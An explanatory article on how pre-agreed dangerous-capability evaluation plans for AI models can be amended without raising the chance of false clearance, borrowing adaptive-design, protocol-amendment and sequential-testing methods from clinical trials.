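# Revising pre-agreed AI evaluation plans: adaptive designs and change control

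## What an evaluation plan fixes and why it may have to change

Before a developer releases an advanced AI model, the developer and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can help cause serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. If the testers conclude that the model is below a stated level of capability, a conclusion called clearance, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. Otherwise the developer adds protections, tests further or holds the model back. An evaluation plan is the written agreement on which tests the model will take, how the testers will run and score them, and which results lead to which decision.

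Such plans go out of date when testers find better ways to draw out what a model can do, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) becomes too easy, or a new danger comes to light after the parties have signed. Parties that refuse every change may end up with a test that misses the danger, but if they allow any change, they can fit the test to the answer they want. People who run drug trials and regulate medical devices have faced the same problem for decades, and AI testers can borrow some of their methods.

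### The parts of a plan

A plan starts from the decision that the test will inform. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend working from that decision to the threat, then to the capability an attacker would need from the model, and finally to the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. This gives a team grounds for choosing what to test, which it would lack if it started from a convenient benchmark. In their example, a decision-maker worries that an AI system could help software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure from the inside. The test leaves out general programming skill, which these insiders already have, and scouting a target from outside, but it includes moving from machine to machine within a network.

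A full plan has seven parts, shown here with an invented test of computer break-ins.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which capability matters, and for which threat | Can the model break into company networks well enough to make an unskilled attacker dangerous? |
| Tasks | Which test items count, and how many | 200 break-ins on simulated networks |
| Harness | The software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and collects its answers | One named version, with a command line and no internet access |
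| Elicitation effort | The prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to bring out what the model can do | Ten working days of tuning on practice tasks; a fixed computing budget per attempt |
| Scoring | What counts as a success | One attempt per task; the model succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text |
| Threshold | The level at which the capability becomes dangerous | A true success rate of 20% |
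| Decision | What follows from each result | 30 successes or fewer: clearance. 31 or more: further tests or added safeguards |

Elicitation is the hardest part of the plan to write in advance. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats it as experimentation. Testers adjust prompts and settings between runs, perhaps because the model refuses or misreads tasks, and record each change and its effect. They do this on separate tasks from the ones they score for the final results. A plan written before the model exists therefore cannot include the final prompt, but it can fix how much effort testers will put into elicitation and what material they will use.

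A threshold can be used to "rule out" a capability or to "rule in" one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, distinguishes the two kinds and advises testers to set them before the run. In one of its example passages, a developer has registered in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

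### Why the parties agree early

People agree on a threshold more easily before anyone knows the score. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the threshold in the design phase, because a dispute does far more damage at the final assessment. By then a release date may also be close, and McCaslin and colleagues describe testers working under intense time pressure on commercial schedules.

Early agreement also guards against post hoc rationalisation, which means choosing or justifying a change because of its result while giving other reasons for it. Suppose a team tests whether a model can break into computers, and will clear it if it succeeds in at most 15% of tasks. The model succeeds in 34 of 200, four too many. The team checks those 34 and drops six as faulty because the hidden text was visible in a file the model received at the start. The model now has 28 successes in 194 tasks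 (14.4%) and is cleared. The fault was real, and the team may sincerely believe it was cleaning the data. But nobody checked the 166 failures. If a broken server made ten of those tasks impossible, the correct count was 28 out of 184 (15.2%), which would not have cleared the model.

A rule for excluding faulty tasks, written in advance and applied to successes and failures alike, would have dealt with both problems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on AI tests, includes a check on whether a test's developers stated in advance their grounds for selecting or excluding tasks.

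Cheap computing adds to the temptation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they used during development, because low costs encourage researchers to try many set-ups that readers never see. If a tester runs two independent sets of 200 tasks and reports only the lower score, the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true score is exactly at the 20% threshold rises from about 4% to about 8%.

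*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that a protocol can be fixed before the model it will test exists. Its researchers piloted their method on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for reading and excluding outputs, and the thresholds. They then ran the protocol on six models released later. They could use the same configurations for every model, but a dangerous-capability test has to find the configuration that draws the most capability from each new model, which a fixed plan can make harder.

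### Three kinds of change

Drug regulators already distinguish between kinds of change to a trial. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies write common rules for medicines. It covers planned adaptations, which are changes that the protocol describes before the trial begins and that depend on an interim analysis of data from the trial's own participants. For instance, a trial might start with two doses and drop the less promising one halfway through, under a rule in the protocol.

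E20's scope statement excludes unplanned amendments, such as a change that the trial's monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results. It also excludes design changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, such as a rival company's findings. E20 has been slow to become final. The only final guideline in *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's account of the June 2026 assembly, is an annex on good clinical practice.

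Planned adaptations should be treated separately because, when the protocol contains the trigger, the change and the method of analysis, statisticians can calculate or simulate how often the whole procedure will give a wrong answer. They can't do this for a change nobody had thought of, because there is no procedure to simulate. Planning alone does not keep the error rate down, however. ICH warns that resetting a trial's size from the interim effect can more than double the rate of false positives if the final analysis ignores the change. Statisticians have corrections for such cases, including alpha spending, which divides the permitted error among several looks at the data.

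Most changes to AI evaluation plans fall outside E20's scope. Better elicitation usually comes from work done elsewhere, as when another laboratory publishes a prompting method or builds a tool that lets models work on a task for longer. Sometimes it comes from the test itself, as when a tester reads the transcripts, sees that the model misunderstood its instructions, and rewrites them. That rewrite is an unplanned amendment unless the plan provided for it.

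A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates models. Testers can often predict this from earlier models' scores, so this too is mostly outside information. Saturation is especially harmful to tests meant to rule out a capability. In the laboratory example with the 60% cut-off, once every new model scores above 60%, the outcome is always "test further" and the benchmark can no longer support clearance. Developers respond by changing the test. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it turned the multiple-choice questions of ProtocolQA, a laboratory benchmark, into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test but point out that outsiders cannot follow them without good documentation.

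New hazards are the hardest to foresee. Gekker and colleagues concede that testers often cannot define every threat beforehand, and suggest refining the list as the work proceeds. A cyberattack that uses an unfamiliar technique is information from outside the evaluation. If an AI system behaves alarmingly during a test in a way that none of the tasks measures, the plan requires an unplanned amendment.

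Some of these changes can still be planned. Nobody knows which prompting method will appear next year, but the parties can agree in writing to adopt any method that raises scores on the practice tasks by a set amount. For an evaluation plan, it makes sense to use a broader definition than E20's and count a change as a planned adaptation if the parties wrote down its trigger and content before testing began, even if the trigger lies outside the test. For the remaining changes, timing matters a great deal. Testers who adopt a new method before the run cannot be favouring a result that nobody has seen, but if they adopt it afterwards they could be favouring one they have seen, which is one argument for leaving approval to people who do not know the scores.

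### The error to limit

The statistical test in a drug trial assumes that the drug does not work (the null hypothesis). The drug passes only if its results would be improbable under that assumption. This limits the chance of approving a useless drug, and ICH calls control of that error an essential element of regulatory decisions.

Copying this layout directly in a dangerous-capability test would limit false alarms, when the priority should be to limit missed dangers. Testers would assume that the model is below the threshold unless they had strong evidence otherwise. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 20%, they would raise the alarm only at about 50 successes, so a model with a true success rate of 25% would pass about half the time.

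The test should limit false clearance, which means clearing a model that is at or above the stated threshold. The null hypothesis must therefore be that the model is at or above the threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to certifying language models. Its null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above a chosen tolerance, and it caps the probability of certifying an unreliable model. The opposite error, failing to clear a model that is below the threshold, also does harm. Gekker and colleagues note that over-strict tests constrain development unnecessarily and can erode trust in the tests by the time a real risk emerges.

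Under this arrangement, a small test may be unable to clear any model. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all of ten tasks 11% of the time, so even a score of zero out of ten would not justify clearance at the 5% level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that the problem is worse for rare harms. If the question is whether a model does something harmful on one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful response multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. By the paper's formula, cutting those odds to a twentieth of their starting value would take about 6,000 such prompts.

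### Two hundred tasks and a limit of 30

In the invented plan, the true success rate is the share of tasks the model would solve if testers had an endless supply of similar tasks and kept the same harness and elicitation. Testers clear the model only if they can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that this rate is 20% or more. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would average 40 successes. Its exact binomial probability of scoring 30 or fewer is 4.3%, and of scoring 31 or fewer is 6.3%, so the limit is 30.

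| True success rate | Chance of clearance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 15% | 55% |
| 20% | 4.3% |
| 25% | under 0.1% |

A model at 15% is below the threshold but still fails to get clearance almost half the time. Testing it on more tasks would improve its chances without loosening the standard.

The same 55% applies to a much more worrying case. Suppose a model could solve 20% of the tasks with the best available prompt, but solves only 15% with the testers' elicitation. The testers would then clear it 55 times in 100, even with every step of the calculation correct. The 5% level limits errors from luck but not from weak elicitation.

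Scoring mistakes can do similar damage. Suppose an automated grader recognises 80% of real successes and wrongly credits 2% of failures. Under the conversion Feng and colleagues use, a true success rate of 20% is then measured as 17.6%, and the chance of false clearance at a limit of 30 rises to about 19%. They correct for this by checking the grader against a smaller set of human labels and adjusting the limit.

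The binomial calculation also assumes that tasks are independent, so that success on one does not make success on another more likely. Real test sets often contain families of similar tasks. In an extreme case, with 40 families of five and a model that solves either all or none of each family, the test amounts to 40 independent tasks, and the chance of false clearance is about 29%. NIST, the US standards institute, analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks using statistical methods that can allow for differences between tasks. It found that in many cases these methods measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Assuming independence is good enough to show how a change of plan affects the error rate, but in a real plan, the testers should draw one task from each family or adjust the limit for the overlap.

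## Listing the changes that can be foreseen

Drug companies amend most of their trial protocols, the plans that set out whom a trial will enrol, what it will measure and how statisticians will analyse the results. The same causes recur from trial to trial. People drafting an AI evaluation plan can use the record of these amendments to anticipate changes and provide for them before anyone has seen a score.

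### How often trial protocols change

The most widely used figures come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a Boston research group that has collected data from drug companies and their contractors three times. *Protocol Amendments* (Getz, 2011) describes the first round, *The Impact of Protocol Amendments on Clinical Trial Performance and Cost* (Getz, Stergiopoulos and colleagues, 2016) the second, and *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) the third. All three rounds cover changes, called substantial amendments in the later rounds, that needed approval inside the company and then from an ethics committee or regulator.

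| Year of data collection | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| Protocols | 3,410 | 836 | 950 |
| Amendments analysed | 3,596 | 984 | 2,188 |
| Protocols with at least one amendment | nearly 60% | 57% | 76% |
| Reported average per protocol | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Amendments that companies called avoidable | 34% | 45% | 23% |

The reported averages seem to exclude protocols with no amendments. Across all protocols in the sample, the average was about 1.2 amendments in 2015 and 2.3 in 2022.

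Part of the rise may come from how the companies counted amendments. In 2015 they left out single-country amendments, but Applied Clinical Trials' *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (2023), a trade-magazine article on the third round, lists them among the data collected. For that round, the Tufts researchers asked companies to choose protocols at random, and the companies coded their own data.

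Amending a trial is slow. In the 2022 data, an average of 260 days passed between seeing the need for a change and getting the last approval, and hospitals in the same trial worked from different versions of the protocol for an average of 215 days. Ethics review probably accounts for only a small part of this. *Amendments*, a statistics page from the UK's Health Research Authority, gives a median of 19 days for an ethics committee's opinion on a substantial amendment. But large late-stage (phase III) trials in the Tufts sample ran at an average of 120 sites in 14 countries, and each approval can hold up the next step.

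The cost figures are older, from the 2015 round, and are based on only 52 protocols. The median direct cost of an amendment was $141,000 in phase II, where researchers look for first signs that a drug works, and $535,000 in phase III. In *Navigating Protocol Amendments*, Cole and Thurmond (2026) still rely on the Tufts data and put the direct cost of a phase III amendment at up to $1 million.

An AI evaluation has one harness and a few parties, so the parties could agree on an amendment in days. Delay is therefore not a good excuse for changing a test informally. But they also wouldn't have to spend half a million dollars to adjust a scoring rule, so cost wouldn't deter them from making changes.

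Many trial amendments come before there are any results. Getz, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), *Measuring the Incidence, Causes, and Repercussions of Protocol Amendments*, found that companies had amended more than 40% of protocols before the first patient's first visit. Figures from that first round are rough. The 2011 article gives the share of protocols with amendments as nearly 60%, while the slides in Getz (2012), *Clinical Trial Complexity*, give 69% for what appears to be the same set of amendments.

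Publicly funded trials change too. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 trials funded by Britain's public health-research body and found that 90 had changed their methods after ethical approval, with 846 changes in all. This total is not comparable with the Tufts totals because it counts single changes of method, whereas one amendment in the first Tufts round contained about seven changes. *Analysis of integrated clinical trial protocols in early phases*, which covers 2,969 trial applications, allows a more direct comparison. It found that commercial and non-commercial sponsors both averaged 1.4 substantial amendments per trial.

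### Why they change, and who calls it avoidable

Applied Clinical Trials' *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments* (2016) reports that in the 2015 data, 53% of substantial amendments changed the description of eligible patients, 38% changed the safety assessments, and 35% involved typographical errors. By 2022, 43% of amendments altered the statistical analysis plan, according to CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows*. Changes to the analysis plan deserve the closest look because they can turn a failed trial into a successful one without any new data.

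The causes companies cited most often in the first round were new safety information (19.5%), requests from regulators (18.6%) and changes of strategy (18.4%). Design flaws accounted for 11.3% and trouble recruiting patients for 9%. In 2022, regulators' requests and changes of strategy were the most common causes. Recruitment matters more in some public-sector research. In *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted*, Joshi (2023) examined 242 amendments at one English hospital trust and found that the most common reason was to reach the recruitment target.

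The share of amendments that companies called avoidable rose from about a third to nearly half, then fell to under a quarter. The fall does not prove that planning improved, because the companies graded their own amendments. The grading scheme treats flaws in the protocol as avoidable, but new evidence and regulators' requests as unavoidable. In the latest round, companies called most amendments unavoidable, even though changes of study strategy, which is largely a company's own choice, were among the main reasons for them.

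Joshi's interviews with 11 research staff suggest how people can be too generous when they grade themselves. The amendment forms tended to give the immediate problem, such as slow recruitment. In the interviews, staff traced the same kinds of amendment back to oversights at the start, and especially to teams rushing an application they knew they would have to amend later.

### What an amendment count leaves out

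A count of amendments mixes trivial and serious changes. *Optimizing Palliative Cancer Surgery Trial Completion* describes one American cancer trial with 133 amendments, of which 91 were clarifications, many of them simple edits. Counts also depend on how amendments are categorized. The number of minor amendments that the Health Research Authority handled rose by 42% between 2018 and 2024, largely because it had introduced a new category and moved some changes into it.

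More seriously, a count of changes can't show whether a team was correcting its plan or rationalising a result, and a list of amendments may not either. Coskinas, Simes and colleagues (2020), in *Changes to aspects of ongoing randomised controlled trials with fixed designs*, used data from a trial of a cholesterol drug in 9,014 patients to simulate 100,000 trials in which the drug had no effect. They had 72 defensible analyses to choose from for each trial, differing in the outcome measured, the patients included and the statistical adjustments. When they switched half the trials to another analysis picked at random, 5% gave a false positive, which was the rate they had aimed for. When they instead chose whichever analysis looked most significant, 23% did.

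Trial documents seldom show whether the people who changed a plan knew how the treatments were performing. *Changes to design and analysis elements of research plans* (Coskinas, Simes and Martin, 2022) audited 124 Australian trials and found clear or probable changes in 111. In 101 of those, the auditors could not tell from the documents whether the changes were made with that knowledge. They then asked the investigators, who confirmed changes in 78 trials and said they had made them without that knowledge in 61 of these, though the auditors could not check this.

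### Turning causes into a list

For an AI evaluation plan, asking whether a change is foreseeable is more useful than asking whether it is avoidable. A drug company, for example, cannot avoid new safety information, but it can be fairly sure that some will arrive. Based on their audit, Coskinas and colleagues recommend that protocols include contingency plans for foreseeable problems, such as missing data or too few participants.

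Drafters can look for an AI evaluation counterpart to each cause of clinical trial amendments. Changing which patients are eligible resembles changing which tasks count. A shortage of patients resembles a shortage of valid tasks, and new safety information resembles a report of a hazard that no task measures. The nearest equivalent to a drug company changing strategy is a developer deciding to release a model with tools it lacked during testing.

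Each change on the list needs a trigger and a route. If the drafters can write down the trigger and the exact response, they should make the change a rule, which is a planned adaptation. If they know the kind of change but not its details, the approvers can pre-authorise it, agreeing in advance to any change of that kind that passes a stated check. Any other change has to go through an amendment. The table shows triggers and routes for the invented plan of 200 simulated break-ins, with illustrative figures.

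| Foreseeable change | Trigger | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Remove faulty tasks | A check of all 200 tasks, solved and unsolved, finds one that is impossible or gives away its answer | Rule: drop the task and use the limit listed for the number left |
| Repeat interrupted attempts | Logs show that a server failure ended the attempt | Rule: rerun at most twice, then count a success |
| Correct the automated grader | It disagrees with human graders on more than 5% of a sample | Rule: people regrade every attempt |
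| Adopt a better prompting method | Before the scored run, it raises the practice score by at least five percentage points | Rule: use it in the scored run |
| Match the released product | The developer adds internet access or new tools | Rule: repeat the test with them |
| Replace leaked tasks | Testers find the tasks online, or the model recites them | Rule: switch to a sealed reserve set |
| Replace a saturated benchmark | Three models in a row exceed the limit, though further tests place them below the threshold | Pre-authorisation: harder tasks, after a bridging study that runs old and new versions on the same models |
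| Update the harness | A supplier withdraws a component, or a new model cannot use the old interface | Pre-authorisation: new version, after a bridging study |
| Clarify wording | Testers read an instruction differently, and the choice cannot affect a score | Pre-authorisation: the test coordinator corrects and records it |
| Add a test at a government's request | A written request arrives | Amendment |
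| Cover a new hazard | An incident or expert warning reveals a danger that no task measures | Amendment |
| Move the threshold | New evidence shows that attackers need more or less help than the parties assumed | Amendment; if scores are known, a looser threshold applies only to later models |

The first row shows why the response needs as much care as the trigger. If the testers drop ten faulty tasks but keep the limit at 30 successes, a model whose true success rate is exactly 20% would get clearance about 8% of the time, up from 4.3%. To keep that chance under 5%, the limit has to fall to 28 for 190 tasks and to 26 for 180. If the drafters write these limits into the plan, nobody has to choose one after seeing the score. Counting a repeatedly interrupted attempt as a success is a similar precaution, since it prevents a broken server from helping a model get clearance, although it can delay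 clearance.

Some triggers leave room for judgement, such as whether a task is impossible, so the person applying the first rule should see the tasks without the model's results.

Flexible wording can avoid some amendments without a longer list of foreseen changes. Joshi's interviewees suggested it for protocols, for instance naming staff roles instead of individuals, and an AI plan can do the same without harm. But a plan that specifies only "suitable prompting" lets testers try several prompts, look at the scores and then decide which prompt was suitable, without an amendment. They would have the same freedom that produced the 23% error rate in the simulation, and there would be no change on record for anyone to question.

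Drafters can also find mistakes by running the whole plan on an older model before they sign it. The people who will carry out the real test should run it, because they are most likely to notice an ambiguous instruction or a task that does not work. In the trials that Mott and colleagues reviewed, feedback from hospitals was among the most common stated reasons for changes, and 45% of the changes with known dates came within a year of ethical approval. A rehearsal with an older model can miss problems, because a stronger model may find a way out of the simulated network, or a shortcut to the hidden text, that the older one never tried.

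## Setting interim looks and stopping rules in advance

Drafters can expect that somebody will want to stop a test early or extend it. If a model solves almost none of the first 100 tasks, running the other 100 may look like a waste of money. If it misses clearance by one task, the developer may ask for more tasks. In both cases people decide after seeing a score, which raises the chance of false clearance unless the plan accounts for this. Medical statisticians developed methods for doing so between the 1960s and the 1980s. These methods suit an AI test that counts successes, provided the model stays the same throughout.

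### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists, and each further look at the growing data raises the chance of a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this increase in 1969 for researchers who study a useless treatment, analyse all the data collected so far at equally spaced points, and stop at the first result that is significant at the 5% level. These researchers wrongly declare success about 8% of the time with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. If they could keep looking forever, they would be certain to find a significant result eventually.

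Running five separate experiments, of which only one has to succeed, carries a higher risk of a false positive than looking five times at one experiment. If each separate experiment is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The risk is lower with repeated looks because they share data. Four-fifths of the data at the fifth look were already analysed at the fourth, so the correlation between the two results is about 0.89, and a trial that shows nothing at the fourth look will usually show nothing at the fifth. Separate experiments share no data, so each one is a new chance of a false positive. A tester who reruns the whole test on fresh tasks and reports the best run is running separate experiments and therefore has the higher risk.

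Extending a test that has narrowly failed also counts as another look. Suppose the testers in the invented plan run 100 more tasks whenever a model scores between 31 and 35 out of 200. They then clear the model if its total is at most 48 out of 300, the ordinary 5% limit for a test of that size. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would be cleared 6.4% of the time, up from 4.3% without the extension.

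### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

ICH uses the term group sequential design for a trial in which researchers analyse the results at preset points and can stop early if the treatment clearly works. Statisticians first fix the number of looks and the total risk of a false positive they will accept. At each look, they calculate a z-score, the number of standard errors between the result and what they would expect if the treatment had no effect. In an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant. Because they know how much data the looks share, they can raise this threshold until an ineffective treatment has only a 5% chance of crossing it at one or more looks.

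In 1977, Pocock proposed using the same z-score threshold at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 that the threshold should start very high and fall as data accumulate. With five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming threshold at look *k* is 2.040 × √(5/*k*). The table gives both sets of thresholds for five equally spaced looks, with the significance level each would correspond to in a single test.

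| Look | Pocock: z-score | Pocock: level | O'Brien-Fleming: z-score | O'Brien-Fleming: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 4.562 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 3.226 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 2.634 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 2.281 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 2.040 | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary gives researchers a realistic chance of stopping at the first look, but it requires stronger evidence at the final analysis. A final z-score of 2.2 would count as a success under O'Brien-Fleming and in a trial without interim looks, but not under Pocock. Because the O'Brien-Fleming boundary makes early stopping so hard, its final threshold is almost the same as in a trial without interim looks.

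For dangerous-capability tests, O'Brien-Fleming seems the better default because testers who clear a model early have results from the fewest tasks and have had the least time to check transcripts for signs of weak elicitation. ICH raises a similar concern about drug trials. When a trial stops early for success, researchers learn less about side effects and particular groups of patients, so there is usually a limit on how early a look should come.

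### Spending the error

Both boundaries assume that looks happen on schedule, which is hard to arrange. ICH gives the example of a monitoring committee that meets on set calendar dates, when the number of patients with results may differ from the plan. In 1983, Lan and DeMets got around this by having statisticians decide in advance how quickly to use up the permitted error, called alpha, while leaving the dates of the looks open.

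They write this decision down as an alpha-spending function, which gives the total error they may have used once they have a share *t* of the planned data. Lan and DeMets offered one function that behaves roughly like the O'Brien-Fleming boundary and another that behaves roughly like Pocock's:

O'Brien-Fleming type: α(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(*z* / √*t*)

Pocock type: α(*t*) = α × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*)

Here α is the total error, which is 0.05 in the invented plan. Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *z* is 1.96, the point with 2.5% of the normal curve above it. Both functions start at zero and reach 5% when all the data are in. Halfway through, the O'Brien-Fleming type allows 0.56% error and the Pocock type allows 3.10%.

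To set the limit at any look, statisticians need to know how much data they have and how much of the allowed error earlier looks have used. They don't need to know when later looks will take place, so they can move a look or add one, provided the score doesn't influence the timing. If testers add a look because the model is doing badly, they give themselves an extra chance to clear the model that the calculation doesn't account for.

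### One look at 100 tasks

Suppose the testers in the invented plan, where low scores lead to clearance, also look at the results once at the halfway point, using the O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function. The function allows a 0.56% chance of wrongly clearing a model at that look. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% has a 0.23% chance of scoring 9 or fewer out of 100, and a 0.57% chance of scoring 10 or fewer. Because 0.57% is just over the allowance, the testers can clear a model at halfway only if it scores 9 or fewer.

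By the end, the total chance of wrongly clearing a model may be at most 5%. The testers have to count every way a model could be cleared, including passing at halfway when it would have failed at the end. The total is 4.37% with a final limit of 30 and 6.38% with a limit of 31, so the final limit can stay at 30 despite the early look.

| Rule | Limit after 100 tasks | Limit after 200 tasks | Error spent at 100 | Error spent at 200 | Total |
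|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interim look | none | 30 | none | 4.30% | 4.30% |
| Ordinary 5% test at both points | 13 | 30 | 4.69% | 2.59% | 7.28% |
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 9 | 30 | 0.23% | 4.14% | 4.37% |
| Pocock type | 12 | 29 | 2.53% | 1.94% | 4.47% |

A model with a true rate of 10% would be cleared at the halfway point 45% of the time under the O'Brien-Fleming limits and 80% of the time under Pocock's. The test would take an average of 155 tasks under O'Brien-Fleming and 120 under Pocock. The chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 15% stays at 55% under O'Brien-Fleming but falls to 51% under Pocock.

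If a server problem delays the look until 120 tasks are complete, the testers recalculate the limits. The O'Brien-Fleming function now allows a 1.14% chance of a false positive at that look, so the limit there becomes 13. The final limit is still 30.

All of this assumes that the first 100 tasks are a random half of the 200. Test sets often come sorted by type or difficulty, which can make the calculation wrong. Suppose a model would solve 12% of the tasks in the first half and 28% in the second, for an overall rate of 20%. It would get clearance at the halfway look 23% of the time instead of 0.23%. The plan should therefore require testers to shuffle the tasks before the run and record the order.

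AI tasks also run in parallel, so some will still be unfinished at an interim look. Drug trials have the same difficulty with patients whose results arrive after the decision to stop. ICH wants companies to report both the interim result and the result with all the data, and to investigate any meaningful difference between them. An evaluation plan could go further and withhold clearance until the remaining tasks have finished and someone has explained any jump in the success rate.

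Many AI tests don't need an interim look. ICH notes that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when patients enrol quickly compared with the time it takes to see an outcome, because most will have joined before anyone can act on early results. A developer that can run 200 simulated break-ins overnight is in much the same position. Interim looks are worth planning when each task takes a lot of time or money, for example because an AI agent needs several days to complete it or an expert has to grade it.

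### Stopping when clearance is out of reach

A futility rule ends a trial that is unlikely to succeed. In a clearance test, it ends the run when the model has solved so many tasks that it is unlikely to be cleared, and the developer moves on to further tests or added safeguards. Suppose the testers in the example stop if the model solves 21 or more of the first 100 tasks. If they continued, the model could be cleared only by solving at most nine of the remaining 100. A model with a true solve rate of 25% would trigger this rule about 85% of the time, saving half the tasks. For a model with a true rate of 15%, the rule would reduce the chance of clearance by only about 0.2 percentage points.

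This rule is non-binding, meaning the testers can ignore it without raising the rate of false clearance. The limits of 9 and 30 keep that rate under 5% if every test runs to the end, and stopping some tests without clearance can only lower it.

A binding rule works differently because statisticians set the other limits on the assumption that testers will follow it. If the plan ends every test with 17 or more successes at the halfway point, the final limit can rise from 30 to 31, with a 4.9% chance of false clearance. If the testers reach 17 but continue and still use the limit of 31, that chance rises to 6.4%.

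ICH generally recommends non-binding rules because the people deciding whether to stop may need to consider safety or other evidence besides the main result. Non-binding rules also suit AI evaluations because developers under commercial pressure will ask for the rest of the run, and testers can agree without weakening the test. Testers may also want to run the remaining tasks to learn how far above the threshold the model is.

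### What early stopping does to the score

Researchers who stop when results look extreme will, on average, report results that are too extreme. In the 200-task example, a model cleared at the halfway look always has a measured success rate of 9% or less, whatever its true rate. If the true rate is 15%, the measured rate of models cleared at that look averages about 8%.

The average score over all tests of that model, including those that run to the end, is 14.8%, which is hardly biased. This helps explain why statisticians disagree about how much the problem matters. ICH expects companies to plan estimates that correct for early stopping. Berry Consultants (2025), a firm that designs adaptive trials, responded that the bias is often too small to threaten a trial's conclusions and that companies should measure it before using special methods.

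The bias doesn't harm the decision to clear a model, because the limits already allow for early stopping, but it causes problems when somebody reuses the score. A developer might report that a cleared model succeeds at 8% of break-ins, and a reader might conclude that it is far below the 20% threshold. If the next model scores 15%, people may see a sudden jump in capability that didn't happen. An evaluation report should state that the test stopped early and give a corrected estimate next to the raw count.

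### Checkpoints are different models

Developers often test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. Each checkpoint is a different model with its own true success rate, so its results do not add to the evidence about any other. A series of checkpoint results is therefore not equivalent to a series of interim looks in a trial, where the treatment stays the same and later data add to the evidence about the same quantity.

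Testers who pool results from an early checkpoint with results from the finished model can clear a dangerous model. Suppose they run 100 tasks on a checkpoint with a true rate of 10% and 100 on the finished model, whose true rate is 25%. The combined score will be 30 or less out of 200 about 20% of the time. If they ran all 200 tasks on the finished model, the score would be that low less than 0.1% of the time.

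Alpha spending is also unnecessary if the developer will release only the finished model and runs a separate full test on it. The error rate of that test is 4.3%, no matter how many checkpoints were tested earlier. The developer can still use the earlier results as a warning that capability is rising, or as a trigger for the full test.

The risk of a false clearance rises when the developer can release any checkpoint that passed. This resembles the five separate experiments. If five checkpoints each have a true rate of 20% and are tested on separate tasks, the chance of at least one false clearance is about 20%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by five and test each checkpoint at the 1% level. This lowers the limit to 26 successes out of 200 and the chance of at least one false clearance to about 3%. The developer could also choose a checkpoint on other grounds and then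 test it on new tasks.

Alpha spending fits repeated tests of one fixed model. The weights, harness and elicitation must stay the same, and the tasks must come from the same pool. An outside tester that receives expensive tasks in batches could use it, as could a government institute that re-tests a released model every few months with fresh tasks. The institute would first have to confirm that the developer had not updated the model since the last test. A tester who switches to a better prompt halfway through is measuring something different and should start the count again.

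### Tests that allow a look after every task

Alpha spending still requires testers to fix the maximum number of tasks in advance. With anytime-valid methods, they don't need to set a maximum. They can check the results after every task, stop when they like and later decide to continue, all without exceeding the planned error rate.

One such method uses e-values, which measure evidence as the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. In the invented plan, the tester starts with a stake of 1, which is multiplied by 1.125 for each task the model fails and by 0.5 for each task it solves. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 10% success rate divided by its probability at a 20% success rate, which gives 0.9/0.8 for a failure and 0.1/0.2 for a success. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher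 rate, the stake shrinks on average.

A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that a stake of 1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore clear the model as soon as the stake reaches 20, however often anyone has looked at the results. The stake reaches 20 if the model fails all of the first 26 tasks, or if it solves at most 10 of the first 100 or 25 of the first 200.

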